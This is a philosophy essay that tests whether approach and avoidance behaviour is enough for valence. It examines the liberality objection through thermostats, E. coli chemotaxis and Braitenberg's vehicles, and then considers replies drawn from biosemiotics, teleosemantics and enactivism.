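# Do approach and avoidance make a system valenced? The liberality objection

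## What the approach–avoidance criterion says and why it may admit too much

Valence is the positive or negative character of states such as pleasure and pain. Barlassina, in *Valence*, says that an experience has valence if it feels good or bad. Hunger, boredom, the taste of a good pudding and the enjoyment of a joke have little in common as experiences except that each is pleasant or unpleasant to some degree. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, adds that valence changes over time. Someone who stubs a toe feels nothing for a moment, then a sharp pain, then a slow return to normal. Unlike the pain, the belief that stubbed toes hurt can last for years without the person feeling any pain.

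Valence also has effects. Pain from a hot pan makes a cook pull back their hand and handle the next pan more carefully, and pleasure keeps a person eating. We can describe these effects without mentioning how anything feels, so philosophers distinguish valenced experience from functional valence. A valenced experience is a conscious state that feels good or bad to the one who has it. Functional valence is a state that has these kinds of effects, whether or not anyone feels it.

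The difference matters morally because many philosophers hold that sentience, the capacity for valenced experience, makes a being a moral patient, one whose interests count for their own sake. Functional valence alone does not make a being a moral patient. On the view that Williams sets out, sentience requires both functional valence and that the valenced states be conscious. Finding functional valence in a bacterium would show that it meets the first requirement, but showing that its states are conscious would take a further argument.

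Whether valence can exist without consciousness is disputed. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, draws on the philosopher Peter Carruthers to set out two views. On the first, valence is a felt quality, intrinsically good or bad, that some experiences have. Valence then requires consciousness, and "functional valence" only resembles valence. On the second, valence is a representation of how good or bad things are for the organism. Such a representation need not be conscious, so a creature might have valence and feel nothing.

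### The criterion in a weak and a strong form

Valence has been linked to movement since Kurt Lewin introduced the term to psychology for the forces that attract people to desirable objects and repel them from undesirable ones (Shuman, Sander and Scherer 2013, *Levels of Valence*). Most researchers now put feeling first. In *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence*, Walle and Dukes (2023) surveyed 175 affective scientists, recruited through journal boards and mailing lists. Asked to choose among five characterisations of valence from the literature, 79% chose "a subjective feeling of good or bad". But when the same people rated each option from 0 to 100, "a tendency to approach or avoid a stimulus or event" still got a mean of about 40. This is weak evidence, because the survey was informal and the ratings varied widely, but it suggests that many researchers still consider approach and avoidance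 part of valence.

Under the approach–avoidance criterion, a system has valence if it tends to move toward, keep or repeat some conditions and to leave, end or prevent others. The criterion gives a sufficient condition for valence, so it does not imply that every valenced state leads to approach or avoidance. It is therefore compatible with the observation, which Walle and Dukes also make, that fear can lead to attack, flight or freezing.

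The approach–avoidance criterion is attractive because movement is observable and is what one would expect valence to produce. Non-human animals, with few exceptions, cannot report their emotions, as *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* points out, so a researcher who wants to know whether an octopus has valenced states must start from something observable. Williams describes the motivational role of valence in terms of "more-of-this" actions (maintain, approach, repeat) and "less-of-this" actions (terminate, avoid, withdraw), with stronger pleasures and displeasures tending to motivate more strongly.

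Under the weak form of the criterion, a system is valenced if it reliably moves toward some conditions and away from others, whatever goes on inside it. Taken literally, this is permissive enough to include a compass needle, which swings back to north when someone pushes it away.

The strong form also requires the system to have an internal state that registers its conditions and causes the approach or avoidance. One can borrow some of the minimal conditions that Williams places on any candidate for valence. Something in the state should distinguish positive from negative, and the state should come in degrees and respond to its triggers in a reasonably systematic way. It should also occur at a particular time, as a pain does, rather than being stored like a belief. The compass needle no longer qualifies, or at least it is hard to say which of its states would meet these requirements.

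The thermostat apparently still qualifies. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends one way as the room cools and the other way as it warms, and this switches the heating on and off. How far the strip bends depends on the temperature. The bending is therefore an internal state with a sign and a degree. It occurs here and now, tracks the temperature, and causes the device to keep one condition and end another. Williams, writing about language models, calls the presence of some internal state an extremely weak condition, and the thermostat supports this claim.

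Some researchers attribute valence even to very simple organisms. The emotion researcher Bliss-Moreau thinks that affect (a state with valence and a level of arousal) is likely present in most organisms other than plants, if only in rudimentary form. Her example is bacteria, which move toward food and away from acid. She takes this to indicate that they use "signals about affective value" to guide their behaviour (quoted in Viola, 2017, *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, a commentary on Bliss-Moreau's paper of the same name). Her conclusion takes the strong form because it concerns a signal that guides movement, but the evidence she cites is only the movement.

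Lyon and Kuchling (2021), in *Valuing what happens*, consider valence from a biological perspective. They find a common idea in the recent neuroscience of emotion, that emotion is the body's way of driving an organism to secure its survival, thriving and reproduction. Without further restriction, that idea would extend to every living thing, because every organism must secure its survival. Lyon and Kuchling open by admitting that nobody can currently say where in nature valence is found.

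### The liberality objection

The liberality objection applies the criterion to the simplest things that satisfy it. In steps:

1. Approaching some conditions and avoiding others is enough for a system to have valence.
2. A thermostat, or a bacterium, approaches some conditions and avoids others.
3. A thermostat, or a bacterium, has no valence.
4. So approaching some conditions and avoiding others is not enough for valence.

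The first three statements cannot all be true, and anyone who wants to reject the conclusion has to give up the second or the third. A single counterexample is enough to refute the criterion. Bliss-Moreau can accept that bacteria have valence, but the thermostat would still be a counterexample. To exclude it, she would need a reason why being alive makes the difference, and the criterion as stated doesn't include one.

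One reply rejects step 3 and accepts that the simple systems have valence, though perhaps very little. Bliss-Moreau takes this position on bacteria. Viola objects that it makes an unjustified move from behaviour to feeling. Psychologists validated valence and arousal as dimensions of human experience largely through people's reports of their feelings, and bacteria provide no such reports. He adds that the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, whom Bliss-Moreau cites, hardly supports her. LeDoux traces animal behaviour back to mechanisms that bacteria also have, but he calls them "survival circuits" and advises against ascribing felt states on that basis.

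LeDoux's caution suggests a milder response to step 3, which is to ask what "valence" means in it. If it means felt valence in step 3 and functional valence in step 1, the two statements do not conflict, and a bacterium could have functional valence while feeling nothing. I think it is fair to call this the crux. Step 3 is persuasive mostly because hardly anyone supposes that a thermostat suffers in a cold room. It is far less obvious that nothing in the thermostat plays even the causal role of valence, and an objector who relies on that claim has to say what the role includes.

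Others reject step 2. They may say that the thermostat does not approach anything, because it only closes a circuit and it is the householder who wants a warm room. This reply has some force, but it requires "approach" to mean more than physical movement or regulation. If it means movement that the system makes because it finds the goal good, then the criterion assumes the valence it is meant to explain. The philosopher David Armstrong saw the same danger for accounts of mind in general. He distinguished physical behaviour from "behaviour proper", which already implies a relation to a mind, and concluded that an account of mental concepts must start from physical behaviour to avoid circularity.

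The remaining option, which *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* takes, is to give up step 1 and look for something that must accompany approach and avoidance. The paper argues that choice alone cannot show affect, because many choices are automatic and may be mere reflexes to a narrow range of stimuli. It accepts as evidence of affect only learned choices that influence later decisions, or responses that draw on a set of actions in a complex situation.

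Some reasons for giving up step 1 don't involve thermostats. Williams warns against identifying valence with the motivation to pursue or avoid, because studies of mammals suggest that liking a thing and wanting it depend on distinct brain networks and neurotransmitters. Liking and wanting normally occur together, but if they can occur separately, an animal may pursue what it does not enjoy. Experimenters already treat the two as different quantities in people. In some of the studies behind *Psychophysiology of positive and negative emotions*, participants rated how pleasant they felt, and in others they rated their urge to move toward or away from something.

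One may read the criterion as a definition of valence or as evidence for it. The second reading is in the spirit of *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, where approach and avoidance help to reveal what an animal values. The objection applies to both readings, because behaviour that things without valence also show can't be what valence is and, by itself, can't do much to establish that a system has it.

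### Liberalism, chauvinism and a test with two sides

Block raised an earlier version of this worry in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), which examines the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between sensory inputs, behaviour and other mental states. Functionalists had accused behaviourists, who look only at inputs and outputs, of liberalism, which is ascribing mental properties to things that lack them. They had also accused physicalists, who identify pain with a state of the brain, of chauvinism, which is withholding mental properties from systems that have them, such as a creature with a mind but no brain. Block argued that functionalists face the same two charges, and that any version of their view that avoids liberalism is chauvinist.

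Block gives the example of a toy theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and the sound "ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. A functionalist who used this theory would define pain as the state that is caused by skin damage and causes both "ouch" and a second state that wrinkles the brow. Block remarks that it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow, a tape recording of "ouch" and two internal states with the right connections. This machine would satisfy the definition without feeling pain.

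The strong form of the approach–avoidance criterion adds an inner cause to the weak form, just as functionalism adds inner causes to behaviourism. But Block's machine already has inner causes, and its designer could add wheels and a rule for backing away from whatever damages its skin without bringing it any closer to pain. A defender may reply that the toy theory is far too simple and that a richer one would do better. Block anticipated this reply with a much larger case, in which a billion people with two-way radios jointly reproduce the functional organisation of a human mind for an hour. He doubted that this system would have experiences either.

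However, an odd consequence does not refute a theory on its own. In *The China Brain*, an abridged version of the essay, Block (1978) bases his argument on the principle that one should reject a doctrine with an absurd conclusion if there is no independent reason to believe the conclusion, no way to explain the absurdity away, and no good reason to believe the doctrine in the first place. Defenders of the approach–avoidance criterion can contest each of these conditions. Many theorists agree that valence motivates approach and avoidance, but this gives defenders only limited support on the third condition, which might seem their best hope. It is a reason to expect approach where there is valence, and a much weaker reason to expect valence where there is approach.

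Block's two charges yield a test for any restriction added to the criterion, which must exclude the simple systems while still including animals. It is easy to meet only one of these demands. For example, a rule that only creatures with language have valence excludes the thermostat, but it also excludes dogs. Mikhalevich describes the same pair of mistakes in research on consciousness, where some theories demand so much that they exclude non-human animals by definition, and others admit them before anyone has gathered evidence. She also passes on a comparison that shows how chauvinism can creep in unnoticed. Anyone who defines flight by the mechanics of a bird's body must conclude that bats and bees do not fly. A requirement modelled too closely on human or mammalian pleasure could go wrong in the same way, which is one side of a wider problem about how detailed a functional definition should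 be.

The test is only as reliable as the verdicts it uses, and some are more secure than others. We can be about as confident as possible that a thermostat is not valenced and that a dog with a broken leg is. Bacteria are less settled, as Bliss-Moreau's view shows. A restriction that admitted thermostats would therefore fail, but one that admitted bacteria, with a good explanation of why, might be a reason to reconsider whether bacteria are valenced.

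## How bacteria, thermostats and Braitenberg vehicles approach and avoid

Whether bacteria belong with thermostats depends partly on what happens inside them, which biologists know in unusual detail for *Escherichia coli*. This bacterium lives in the human gut and is about two micrometres long. It swims toward some chemicals (attractants), such as the amino acids serine and aspartate, and away from others (repellents). Biologists call this chemotaxis, and *E. coli* does it without being able to steer.

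### Runs and tumbles

Berg (1988) explains in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* that the cell swims with about six thin helical filaments, the flagella, each with a rotary motor at its base. While the motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell along a gently curved path, called a run. When motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles nearly in place. Then it runs again in a new, roughly random direction.

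Berg and Brown measured these movements in 1972 with a microscope that automatically followed one swimming cell at a time. Lecuit's *Cellular Motility* reproduces one of their tracks, which lasts 29.5 seconds and contains 26 runs. On average, the cell swam 21.2 micrometres a second, or about ten times its own length each second, and its longest run lasted 3.57 seconds. Across cells, the mean run lasted about 1 second and the mean tumble about 0.1 second. Short runs were the most common because a run is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted.

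These figures are rough. Taute, Gude and colleagues (2015), in *High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, tracked 2,551 cells of the same strain and found typical runs of 0.64 seconds and tumbles of 0.19 seconds. The average speed was 40 micrometres a second, compared with 14 in the 1972 study. They attribute this to differences in how the cells were grown or what they swam in, and add that the older microscope could not keep up with the fastest cells.

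Where the concentration of attractant is the same everywhere, runs and tumbles produce a random walk. In a gradient, runs toward higher concentrations last longer, while runs toward lower concentrations stay about their usual length, which is why Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist".

A simplified case shows how far this bias carries a cell. Suppose that the cell can move only up or down a line, at 20 micrometres a second, and that after each tumble it is equally likely to go either way. Its runs last 1.5 seconds on average up the gradient and 1.0 second down it, and each tumble takes 0.1 second. One average run in each direction then gives:

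- distance up: 20 × 1.5 = 30 micrometres
- distance down: 20 × 1.0 = 20 micrometres
- time, with two tumbles: 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 2.7 seconds
- drift: (30 − 20) ÷ 2.7 ≈ 3.7 micrometres a second

So the cell drifts up the gradient at a little under a fifth of its swimming speed. Real cells swim in three dimensions, and a run at an angle to the gradient carries the cell less far up it. If directions are random, runs that go up the gradient advance the cell by half their length on average, so the same run times would give a drift of about 1.85 micrometres a second. Berg reports 1.7 from simulations of 100 cells for ten minutes each. The agreement is partly luck, since his simulation also included the Brownian motion that knocks a cell off course and a tendency for each new run to lean toward the direction of the last.

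The assumed run times are realistic for a population, but less so for individual cells. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* cites earlier measurements in which upward runs lasted about 1.5 times as long as downward ones. Among the 23 single cells tracked in the same paper, the average difference was smaller, and some cells showed none. Someone watching one bacterium for half a minute might not be able to tell that it was approaching anything.

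### From the receptor to the motor

Receptor proteins span the cell's inner membrane. Attractants and repellents bind to the outer end of a receptor, either directly or by way of another protein, and the inner end sits next to an enzyme called CheA. CheA is a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to proteins, and it attaches them first to itself. *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion* sets out what happens next, which in outline is this:

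1. CheA passes its phosphate to a small protein, CheY.
2. CheY drifts through the cell with the phosphate attached and binds to the motors. This makes clockwise rotation more likely, and so makes a tumble more likely.
3. Another enzyme, CheZ, strips the phosphate from CheY, so the signal fades unless CheA renews it.
4. When an attractant binds to the receptor, CheA becomes less active. Less CheY carries phosphate, the motors go on turning counterclockwise, and the run continues. A repellent makes CheA more active, and a tumble tends to come sooner.

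*Diverse domain architectures of CheA histidine kinase* points out that a fall in attractant has the same effect on CheA as a rise in repellent. One could therefore read CheA's activity as a single scale from better to worse, on which even conflicting gradients would be combined.

The pathway is extremely sensitive. Berg assumes about 600 aspartate receptors per cell and estimates that filling one more of them briefly raises the share of time a motor spends turning counterclockwise by about 0.1, from its normal value of about half. The signal changes only how likely a motor is to turn in each direction, not exactly when it reverses, and two motors on the same cell can reverse at different times.

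With these four steps alone, a cell in a rich solution would hardly ever tumble, even if it was not heading anywhere richer. A slower process prevents this. An enzyme called CheR attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and another enzyme, CheB, removes them. The more methyl groups a receptor carries, the more it activates CheA. CheB works best when CheA has supplied it with phosphate, so when an attractant makes CheA less active, CheB removes fewer methyl groups. They build up until CheA returns to its usual activity. When the attractant's concentration falls again, CheA becomes more active than usual and CheB removes the extra methyl groups.

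*Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* states that this resetting keeps the receptors responsive to further changes. The resetting also gives the cell a short memory, because the methyl groups reflect the attractant level over the last few seconds. Binding at the receptors reflects the current level. CheA's activity depends on both, and therefore on the difference between them.

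### Comparing now with a few seconds ago

A cell this small could hardly find its way by comparing the concentrations at its two ends. Macnab and Koshland explained why in a 1972 paper that Lecuit reproduces. In a gradient that bacteria follow strongly, the two concentrations differ by one part in 10,000. Yet at low concentrations, a small volume of fluid at either end would contain only about 60 molecules of attractant, and that number would vary by chance by about 8 in either direction.

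So they tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time instead. They rapidly mixed *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with a different concentration of attractant. The new concentration was uniform, so there was no gradient. A sudden fall in concentration still made the cells tumble, a sudden rise made them swim unusually smoothly, and both effects gradually wore off.

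Berg describes a gentler version that he and Brown ran in 1974. They used an enzyme to produce attractant evenly throughout the fluid around swimming *E. coli*. All the runs became longer, whichever way a cell was heading. The concentration was rising equally everywhere, so no direction was better than any other, but the cells responded as if they were swimming up a gradient.

To find out how far back the comparison reaches, Berg's group fixed cells to a glass surface by a single flagellum and gave them brief pulses of attractant. Counterclockwise rotation became more likely for about 1 second and less likely for the next 3, and the two effects were equal in total size. In mutants without CheR and CheB the second effect was missing, which ties it to the methyl groups. If we simplify by weighting every moment within each period equally, the cell's signal is:

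signal = average concentration over the last 1 second − average concentration over the 3 seconds before that

The signal is zero whether the concentration stays at 10 units or at 1,000. If the concentration rises by 1 unit a second, the recent average equals the level half a second ago and the older average equals the level 2.5 seconds ago, so the signal is 2 units. A cell that swam straight for four seconds at 20 micrometres a second would in effect compare places 40 micrometres apart, twenty times its own length.

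Berg coloured the tracks in his simulation according to this signal, which he jokingly suggested one might call "happiness". The joke could easily be mistaken for evidence in an argument about valence. The signal is the result of a subtraction, and negative results have no effect in the simulation, so a simulated cell tumbles at its ordinary rate when its surroundings are slowly getting worse. Real cells also ignore slow increases in repellent and slow decreases in attractant, but they respond to faster ones.

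The chemicals that attract a bacterium also differ somewhat from those that feed it. In experiments from 1969 that Lecuit also reproduces, Adler put a fine tube of a chemical into a suspension of *E. coli* and counted the bacteria inside it an hour later. Mutants that could no longer digest the sugar galactose still gathered in tubes of galactose. Normal cells did not gather in tubes of glycerol, although they can live on it. Two years earlier, Armstrong, Adler and Dahl had isolated 40 mutants that swam normally but showed no chemotaxis, and the one they studied most closely still consumed serine.

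Bacteria can therefore approach chemicals that don't benefit them and fail to approach ones that do. In nature they usually approach what benefits them, presumably because natural selection favoured receptors for useful chemicals, but the pathway responds to the chemical and not to the nourishment. This leaves open whether a bacterium values anything when it follows a chemical. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, counts bacteria as agents but not as cognitive ones.

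### The thermostat's rule, and whether it approaches anything

One can write down everything that a simple household thermostat does in a few lines. With a setting of 20 °C, its rule might be:

- below 19.5 °C, switch the heating on
- above 20.5 °C, switch the heating off
- in between, leave the heating as it is

The gap between the two thresholds keeps the heating from switching on and off every few seconds. It also gives the thermostat a little memory, because at 20 °C the heating may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room's temperature crossed last.

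The approach–avoidance criterion covers keeping some conditions and ending others, as well as travel, so it can apply to a thermostat that stays on the wall. A rule that excluded the thermostat for staying put would also exclude much of what animals do. Someone who feels cold may walk to the fire, shiver or put on a jumper, and it would be odd if only the walk showed that they disliked the cold. An adult barnacle cannot travel, but it can avoid something by closing its shell.

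A more serious worry is that many things settle into a steady state. A cup of coffee cools to room temperature, and a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a push. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* calls this pattern attractor dynamics, in which a system tends toward the same state from many starting points and returns to it after a disturbance. The paper notes that many accounts of agency rely on this pattern, often through negative feedback, in which a signal about how close the system is to its goal adjusts what it does. A thermostat does differ from the coffee in having such a signal, but the paper leaves open whether a thermostat is an agent, because that depends on what "goal" means.

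Whether a state of the thermostat's metal strip is positive or negative depends on the whole feedback loop, including the wiring and the heater, so feedback does not put the goal inside the thermostat. Suppose an electrician connects the switch the wrong way round, so that the heating comes on above 20.5 °C and goes off below 19.5 °C. The strip bends exactly as before, but a warm room now gets hotter and a cold one gets colder. If the strip's "cold" position was a negative state because it led to the end of the cold, it no longer is one, even though the strip itself has not changed.

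So holding a temperature counts as approach in the criterion's broad sense, but only of a limited kind. In a heatwave the thermostat can only leave the heating off, so it can't cool the room. It also heats a room at 10 °C no more strongly than a room at 19 °C, only for longer.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg describes imaginary carts with simple sensors and motors. The carts move, so they are harder to dismiss for anyone who finds the thermostat unconvincing because it stays still. *Planet Braitenberg* (Smart 2020) treats them as the basis of thought experiments about how behaviour arises from simple controls and the placement of sensors and motors.

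Four of them have two light sensors at the front and two wheels at the back, each with its own motor. A wire runs from each sensor to one wheel. The wires can stay on the same side or cross over, and they can be excitatory, so that more light makes the wheel turn faster, or inhibitory, so that more light makes it turn slower. Lecture slides from the University of Sussex quote the words that Braitenberg used for the results:

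| Vehicle | Wires | Effect of light on the wheel | Behaviour near a light | Braitenberg's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | same side | faster | turns away and slows down once it has escaped | "COWARD" |
| 2b | crossed | faster | turns toward the light and hits it at speed | "AGGRESSIVE" |
| 3a | same side | slower | turns toward the light, slows and stops facing it | "LOVES" |
| 3b | crossed | slower | slows near the light but turns away from it, and may leave for another | "EXPLORER" |

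If a light is ahead and to the left of the vehicle, the left sensor might read 0.8 and the right sensor 0.6. In this example, each excitatory wire makes its wheel's speed equal to the sensor's reading. Vehicle 2b has crossed wires, so its right wheel runs at 0.8 and its left wheel at 0.6. The right wheel covers more ground, which turns the vehicle left, toward the light. Vehicle 2a has uncrossed wires, so its left wheel runs faster and it turns right, away from the light.

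How fast each vehicle turns depends on the difference between its wheel speeds divided by the distance between its wheels. If a reading of 1 produced a wheel speed of 10 centimetres a second and the wheels were 10 centimetres apart, both vehicles would turn at about 11 degrees a second, in opposite directions.

For the inhibitory vehicles, let the wheel's speed be 1 minus the reading. In 3a the left wheel then runs at 0.2 and the right wheel at 0.4, so the vehicle turns toward the light. In 3b the speeds are swapped, so it turns away. The turns are as sharp as before because the difference is still 0.2. The average speed is 0.3 instead of 0.7, and it drops further as the light gets stronger.

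Braitenberg's words for his vehicles match whether light speeds them up or slows them down, not whether they approach it. Light speeds up 2a and 2b, the vehicles he calls hostile or afraid. He writes that both "DISLIKE" the light, although 2b drives straight at it. Light slows down 3a and 3b, which he calls fond. He writes that both "LIKE" it, although 3b turns away. The approach–avoidance criterion would instead sort the vehicles by direction, with 2b and 3a as positive and 2a and 3b as negative. Both ways of sorting seem natural when one watches the vehicles, and nothing in the wiring favours one over the other.

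Braitenberg meant his descriptions as a warning. He expected readers to use psychological language even though, he wrote, "there is nothing in these vehicles that we have not put in ourselves". But the fact that something built a system does not show that the system lacks valence, since natural selection built both the chemotaxis pathway in *E. coli* and the nervous systems of dogs. It matters more that the builder had to put so little into these vehicles, only two sensors, two motors and two wires.

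Small additions make a vehicle's behaviour look much richer. Vehicle 3c has four pairs of sensors, for light, temperature, oxygen and organic matter, and Braitenberg writes that one "cannot help admitting" that it has a system of "VALUES". In Vehicle 4, a stronger stimulus speeds up the motor up to a certain point, then slows it. Such a vehicle can drive toward a light, turn away when the light gets too strong, and circle back.

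### Which systems meet which form of the criterion

All of these systems meet the weak form, with some allowances. *E. coli* approaches attractants only on average. Vehicle 2a avoids most lights but may drive into one directly ahead, because both sensors then receive equal light and both wheels turn at the same speed.

The strong form also requires an internal cause with a sign and a degree. The four simple vehicles meet this requirement least well, although they look the most like animals. Their signals come in degrees, but 0.8 and 0.6 are only amounts of light. No part of the vehicle computes the difference between the two signals, which turns the vehicle only because both wheels belong to the same cart. That difference distinguishes left from right, not good from bad. If a defender counts the two signals and the wiring together as the internal state, the sign of that state only describes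 which way the vehicle goes, and the strong form adds nothing to the weak one.

The thermostat does better because the position of its metal strip controls the heating, but its response isn't graded and it can't cool a room that is too hot. An engineer could fix both problems by adding a cooling unit and a valve that opens further in colder rooms, so an objector who denies that the thermostat has even functional valence needs a better reason than these gaps.

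*E. coli* meets the strong form most fully. CheA's activity can rise above or fall below its resting level by varying amounts, responds systematically to many chemicals, and alters how the cell moves. But it mostly reflects changes in the surroundings. In a steady environment, rich or poor, the methyl groups tend to bring CheA back to its resting level. This adjustment may not always be complete, since Berg and Brown found longer runs in uniform solutions of serine. A person with a constant toothache, by contrast, does not normally stop feeling it within minutes. Berg also found that, at ordinary concentrations, a cell's behaviour depends only on the last four seconds, so this pathway does not make a cell respond differently to a repellent it has met many times before.

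## Replies that leave the criterion as it is

Defenders of the approach–avoidance criterion can keep it by explaining why bacteria and thermostats don't refute it. They might accept that these systems have valence, or argue that only living things can benefit from approaching something. They might also grant that the systems have functional valence but argue that they aren't sentient because they fail a separate condition for consciousness.

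### Accepting that bacteria have valence

Lyon and Kuchling offer a general reason to expect valence in bacteria. An organism that could not tell advantage from harm would soon die, so every organism must have some way of telling them apart. They propose a framework for investigating valence in any organism. They also note that the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had, twenty years earlier, traced affect back to single-celled life and linked it to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal conditions within survivable limits.

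This reasoning supports functional valence better than it supports feeling, and the paper's subtitle refers only to an approach to valence and "(potentially)" affect. Even functional valence needs further argument. A bacterium could escape acid by one mechanism and heat by another without any state that registered both as bad. Natural selection would then have sorted the good from the bad, and the cell would only respond to acid and heat. In *E. coli*, the activity of the enzyme CheA comes closer to being a shared state of this kind.

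Bacteria also do more than a description of runs and tumbles suggests. In the earlier paper *The cognitive cell*, Lyon points out that an *E. coli* cell has more than 10,000 chemoreceptors, and that each flagellum has about 40 binding sites for the protein that makes it change direction. She compares the usual description of chemotaxis to a study of people that recorded only walking and standing and then averaged the results, which would miss most of what people do.

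*Grounding cognition* reports that *E. coli* also responds to its own energy supply, through a receptor called Aer. This matters for valence because the mutants that gather around a sugar they cannot digest suggest that chemotaxis tracks chemicals rather than nourishment, whereas a cell that monitors its energy is tracking something much closer to its own welfare. Still, a car whose fuel gauge steered it to petrol stations would do something similar, and hardly anyone would say it felt hungry.

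The psychologist Arthur Reber and the cell biologist František Baluška go further and hold that every living cell feels. They argue that behaviour without feeling could only be fixed and reflex-like, and that the earliest cells could not have survived in a changing environment with only such behaviour. Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, asks why flexible behaviour should need feeling. To infer feeling from behaviour, one would have to show that feeling explains something that unfelt self-regulation cannot. Biologists can already explain much of chemotaxis by its chemistry.

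Reber and Baluška's most testable evidence concerns anaesthetics. Drugs that make people unconscious also make some single-celled organisms, such as paramecia, less responsive. If these drugs always worked by removing feeling, paramecia would presumably have feeling too. But according to Thompson, critics reply that anaesthetics affect cells in many ways, so a paramecium may become less responsive for some other reason. Paramecia are also much more complex than bacteria, and the argument would extend to bacteria only if the drugs affected them in the same way.

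*Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems* suggests more specifically that pleasure might accompany a bacterium's swimming and pain its tumbling. This is unlikely, because a cell tumbles regularly even when its surroundings are uniform and full of food. If its runs averaged 1 second and its tumbles 0.1 second, it would be in pain about 9% of the time there. With the run and tumble times that Taute and colleagues measured, the share would be about 23%. CheA's activity would be a better candidate, since it changes when conditions improve or worsen, but that is no reason to think the cell feels the change.

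If single cells feel, we also have to ask what happens to their feelings when they form a body. Reber and Baluška answer that each cell keeps its own sentience and contributes to that of the whole organism, which does not experience its cells' states separately. Thompson compares this to Leibniz's idea that we hear the roar of the sea by perceiving every wave, though we cannot pick out any single one. The comparison makes the proposal easier to imagine but is not evidence for it. On this view, every human body contains trillions of other sentient beings, which is a large conclusion to accept in order to keep the criterion.

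Someone who accepts all this about cells still has to decide whether a thermostat has valence. They could accept that it does, as the writer Brian Tomasik accepts the corresponding result for some software agents. This position is consistent, but the argument from survival does not support it, since a thermostat does not need to tell advantage from harm to survive.

### A parallel from the theory of representation

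Philosophers have accepted results like this elsewhere. In *Liberal Representationalism*, Artiga (2016) argues that many very simple states are genuine representations, meaning they are about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. One of his examples is the stickleback, a small fish. Males develop a red belly in the mating season and attack other fish that have one. Artiga argues that the brain state that triggers the attack is a representation and probably means something like "there is a rival male".

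His argument starts from teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain representation in terms of biological function. In the version he uses, a representation is a state between a sender and a receiver. The sender's function is to produce the state when some condition holds, and the receiver's function is to produce a certain effect in response. A mechanism's function is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured it. The stickleback has a mechanism that detects red bellies and another that starts an attack, so the state that connects them counts as a representation.

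Critics such as the philosopher Tyler Burge object that representation adds nothing to the explanation, because the fish's sensitivity to red and the function of that sensitivity fully explain the attack. Artiga replies that the critics assume the two explanations compete. If being a representation consists in playing a certain functional role, anyone who describes that role has already described the representation. Similarly, explaining melting ice by the motion of molecules does not show that heat doesn't exist.

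A defender of functional valence can use this reply. If functional valence consists in playing a certain role, a complete chemical account of *E. coli* does not show that the cell lacks it. But the reply is much weaker for felt valence, because it would require feeling to be nothing more than a functional role, which Block's examples call into question.

Artiga also considers whether his theory admits too much. The salivary glands produce saliva and the digestive system uses it, so saliva might seem to represent food. The hormone vasopressin makes the kidneys retain more water when the blood becomes too concentrated, so it might represent concentrated blood. He suggests that a further condition could exclude some of these cases, such as requiring the link between a state and its effect to be arbitrary, meaning that a different state could have done the same job. Many other brain states could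 have triggered the stickleback's attack, whereas saliva's connection with digestion is much tighter. He is willing to count hormones as representations, since biologists already describe them as signals. He argues that any remaining odd results have to be weighed against the theory's successes elsewhere.

The approach–avoidance criterion has fewer explanatory benefits than teleosemantics to weigh against its liberality. Teleosemantics offers a general explanation of how a physical state can be about something, and it excludes tree rings and smoke because they do not connect an evolved sender with an evolved receiver. The criterion offers no comparable explanation of what makes a state good or bad for the system in it. Artiga's conclusion is also conditional, since he defends teleosemantics against particular objections and does not claim to have established it.

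His view would support valence in bacteria more directly if valence were itself a representation of value, as Carruthers (2023) argues in *On Valence*. Carruthers holds that valence carries information about what helps or harms an organism's survival and reproduction, and that decision making and learning came to use valence because it carries this information. In *E. coli*, phosphate-carrying CheY would be the obvious candidate for such a signal, with CheA as the sender and the motors as the receiver.

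This argument depends on whether the signal means "things are getting worse" or only "there is less aspartate". Artiga can leave the same question open for the stickleback, because its brain state is a representation whether it stands for a red belly or a rival male. But the question is decisive for valence, because only a representation of value would count. The mutants that swim toward an indigestible sugar don't settle it, since a signal about value can be mistaken. Carruthers himself attributes valence to organisms capable of evaluative learning, such as insects and snails.

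### Tying value to staying alive

Proponents of the enactive approach in cognitive science would explain why value is present in bacteria but not in thermostats. They start from autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced to define life. In a living cell, chemical reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane holds together the chemicals that the reactions need, so neither can last for long without the other.

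Self-production alone turned out to be too weak a definition. Thompson explains that chemists can make vesicles that produce their own membranes but have no metabolism and do not regulate themselves in response to their surroundings. Later theorists therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system distinguishes conditions that bring it closer to the limits of its survival from conditions that take it further away, and acts accordingly. Thompson's main example is bacterial chemotaxis.

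He reconstructs an enactive argument that all life is sentient, which in outline goes as follows:

1. A system that continually maintains itself, would otherwise fall apart, and regulates itself in relation to the limits of its survival responds to events as good or bad for it.
2. Every organism is a system of this kind.
3. To respond to events as good or bad, a system must feel attracted or repelled and have positive or negative affect.
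4. So every organism is sentient.

For someone who wants only functional valence, the first two steps may be enough. They also solve a problem with the thermostat. A miswired thermostat makes a cold room colder, but this is bad only for the householder. The thermostat works as well at 5 °C as at 20 °C, and its metal strip doesn't need the heating to keep existing. If a mutation made *E. coli* swim away from food, the cell itself might starve. Its survival provides a standard of better and worse that doesn't depend on what anyone else wants from it.

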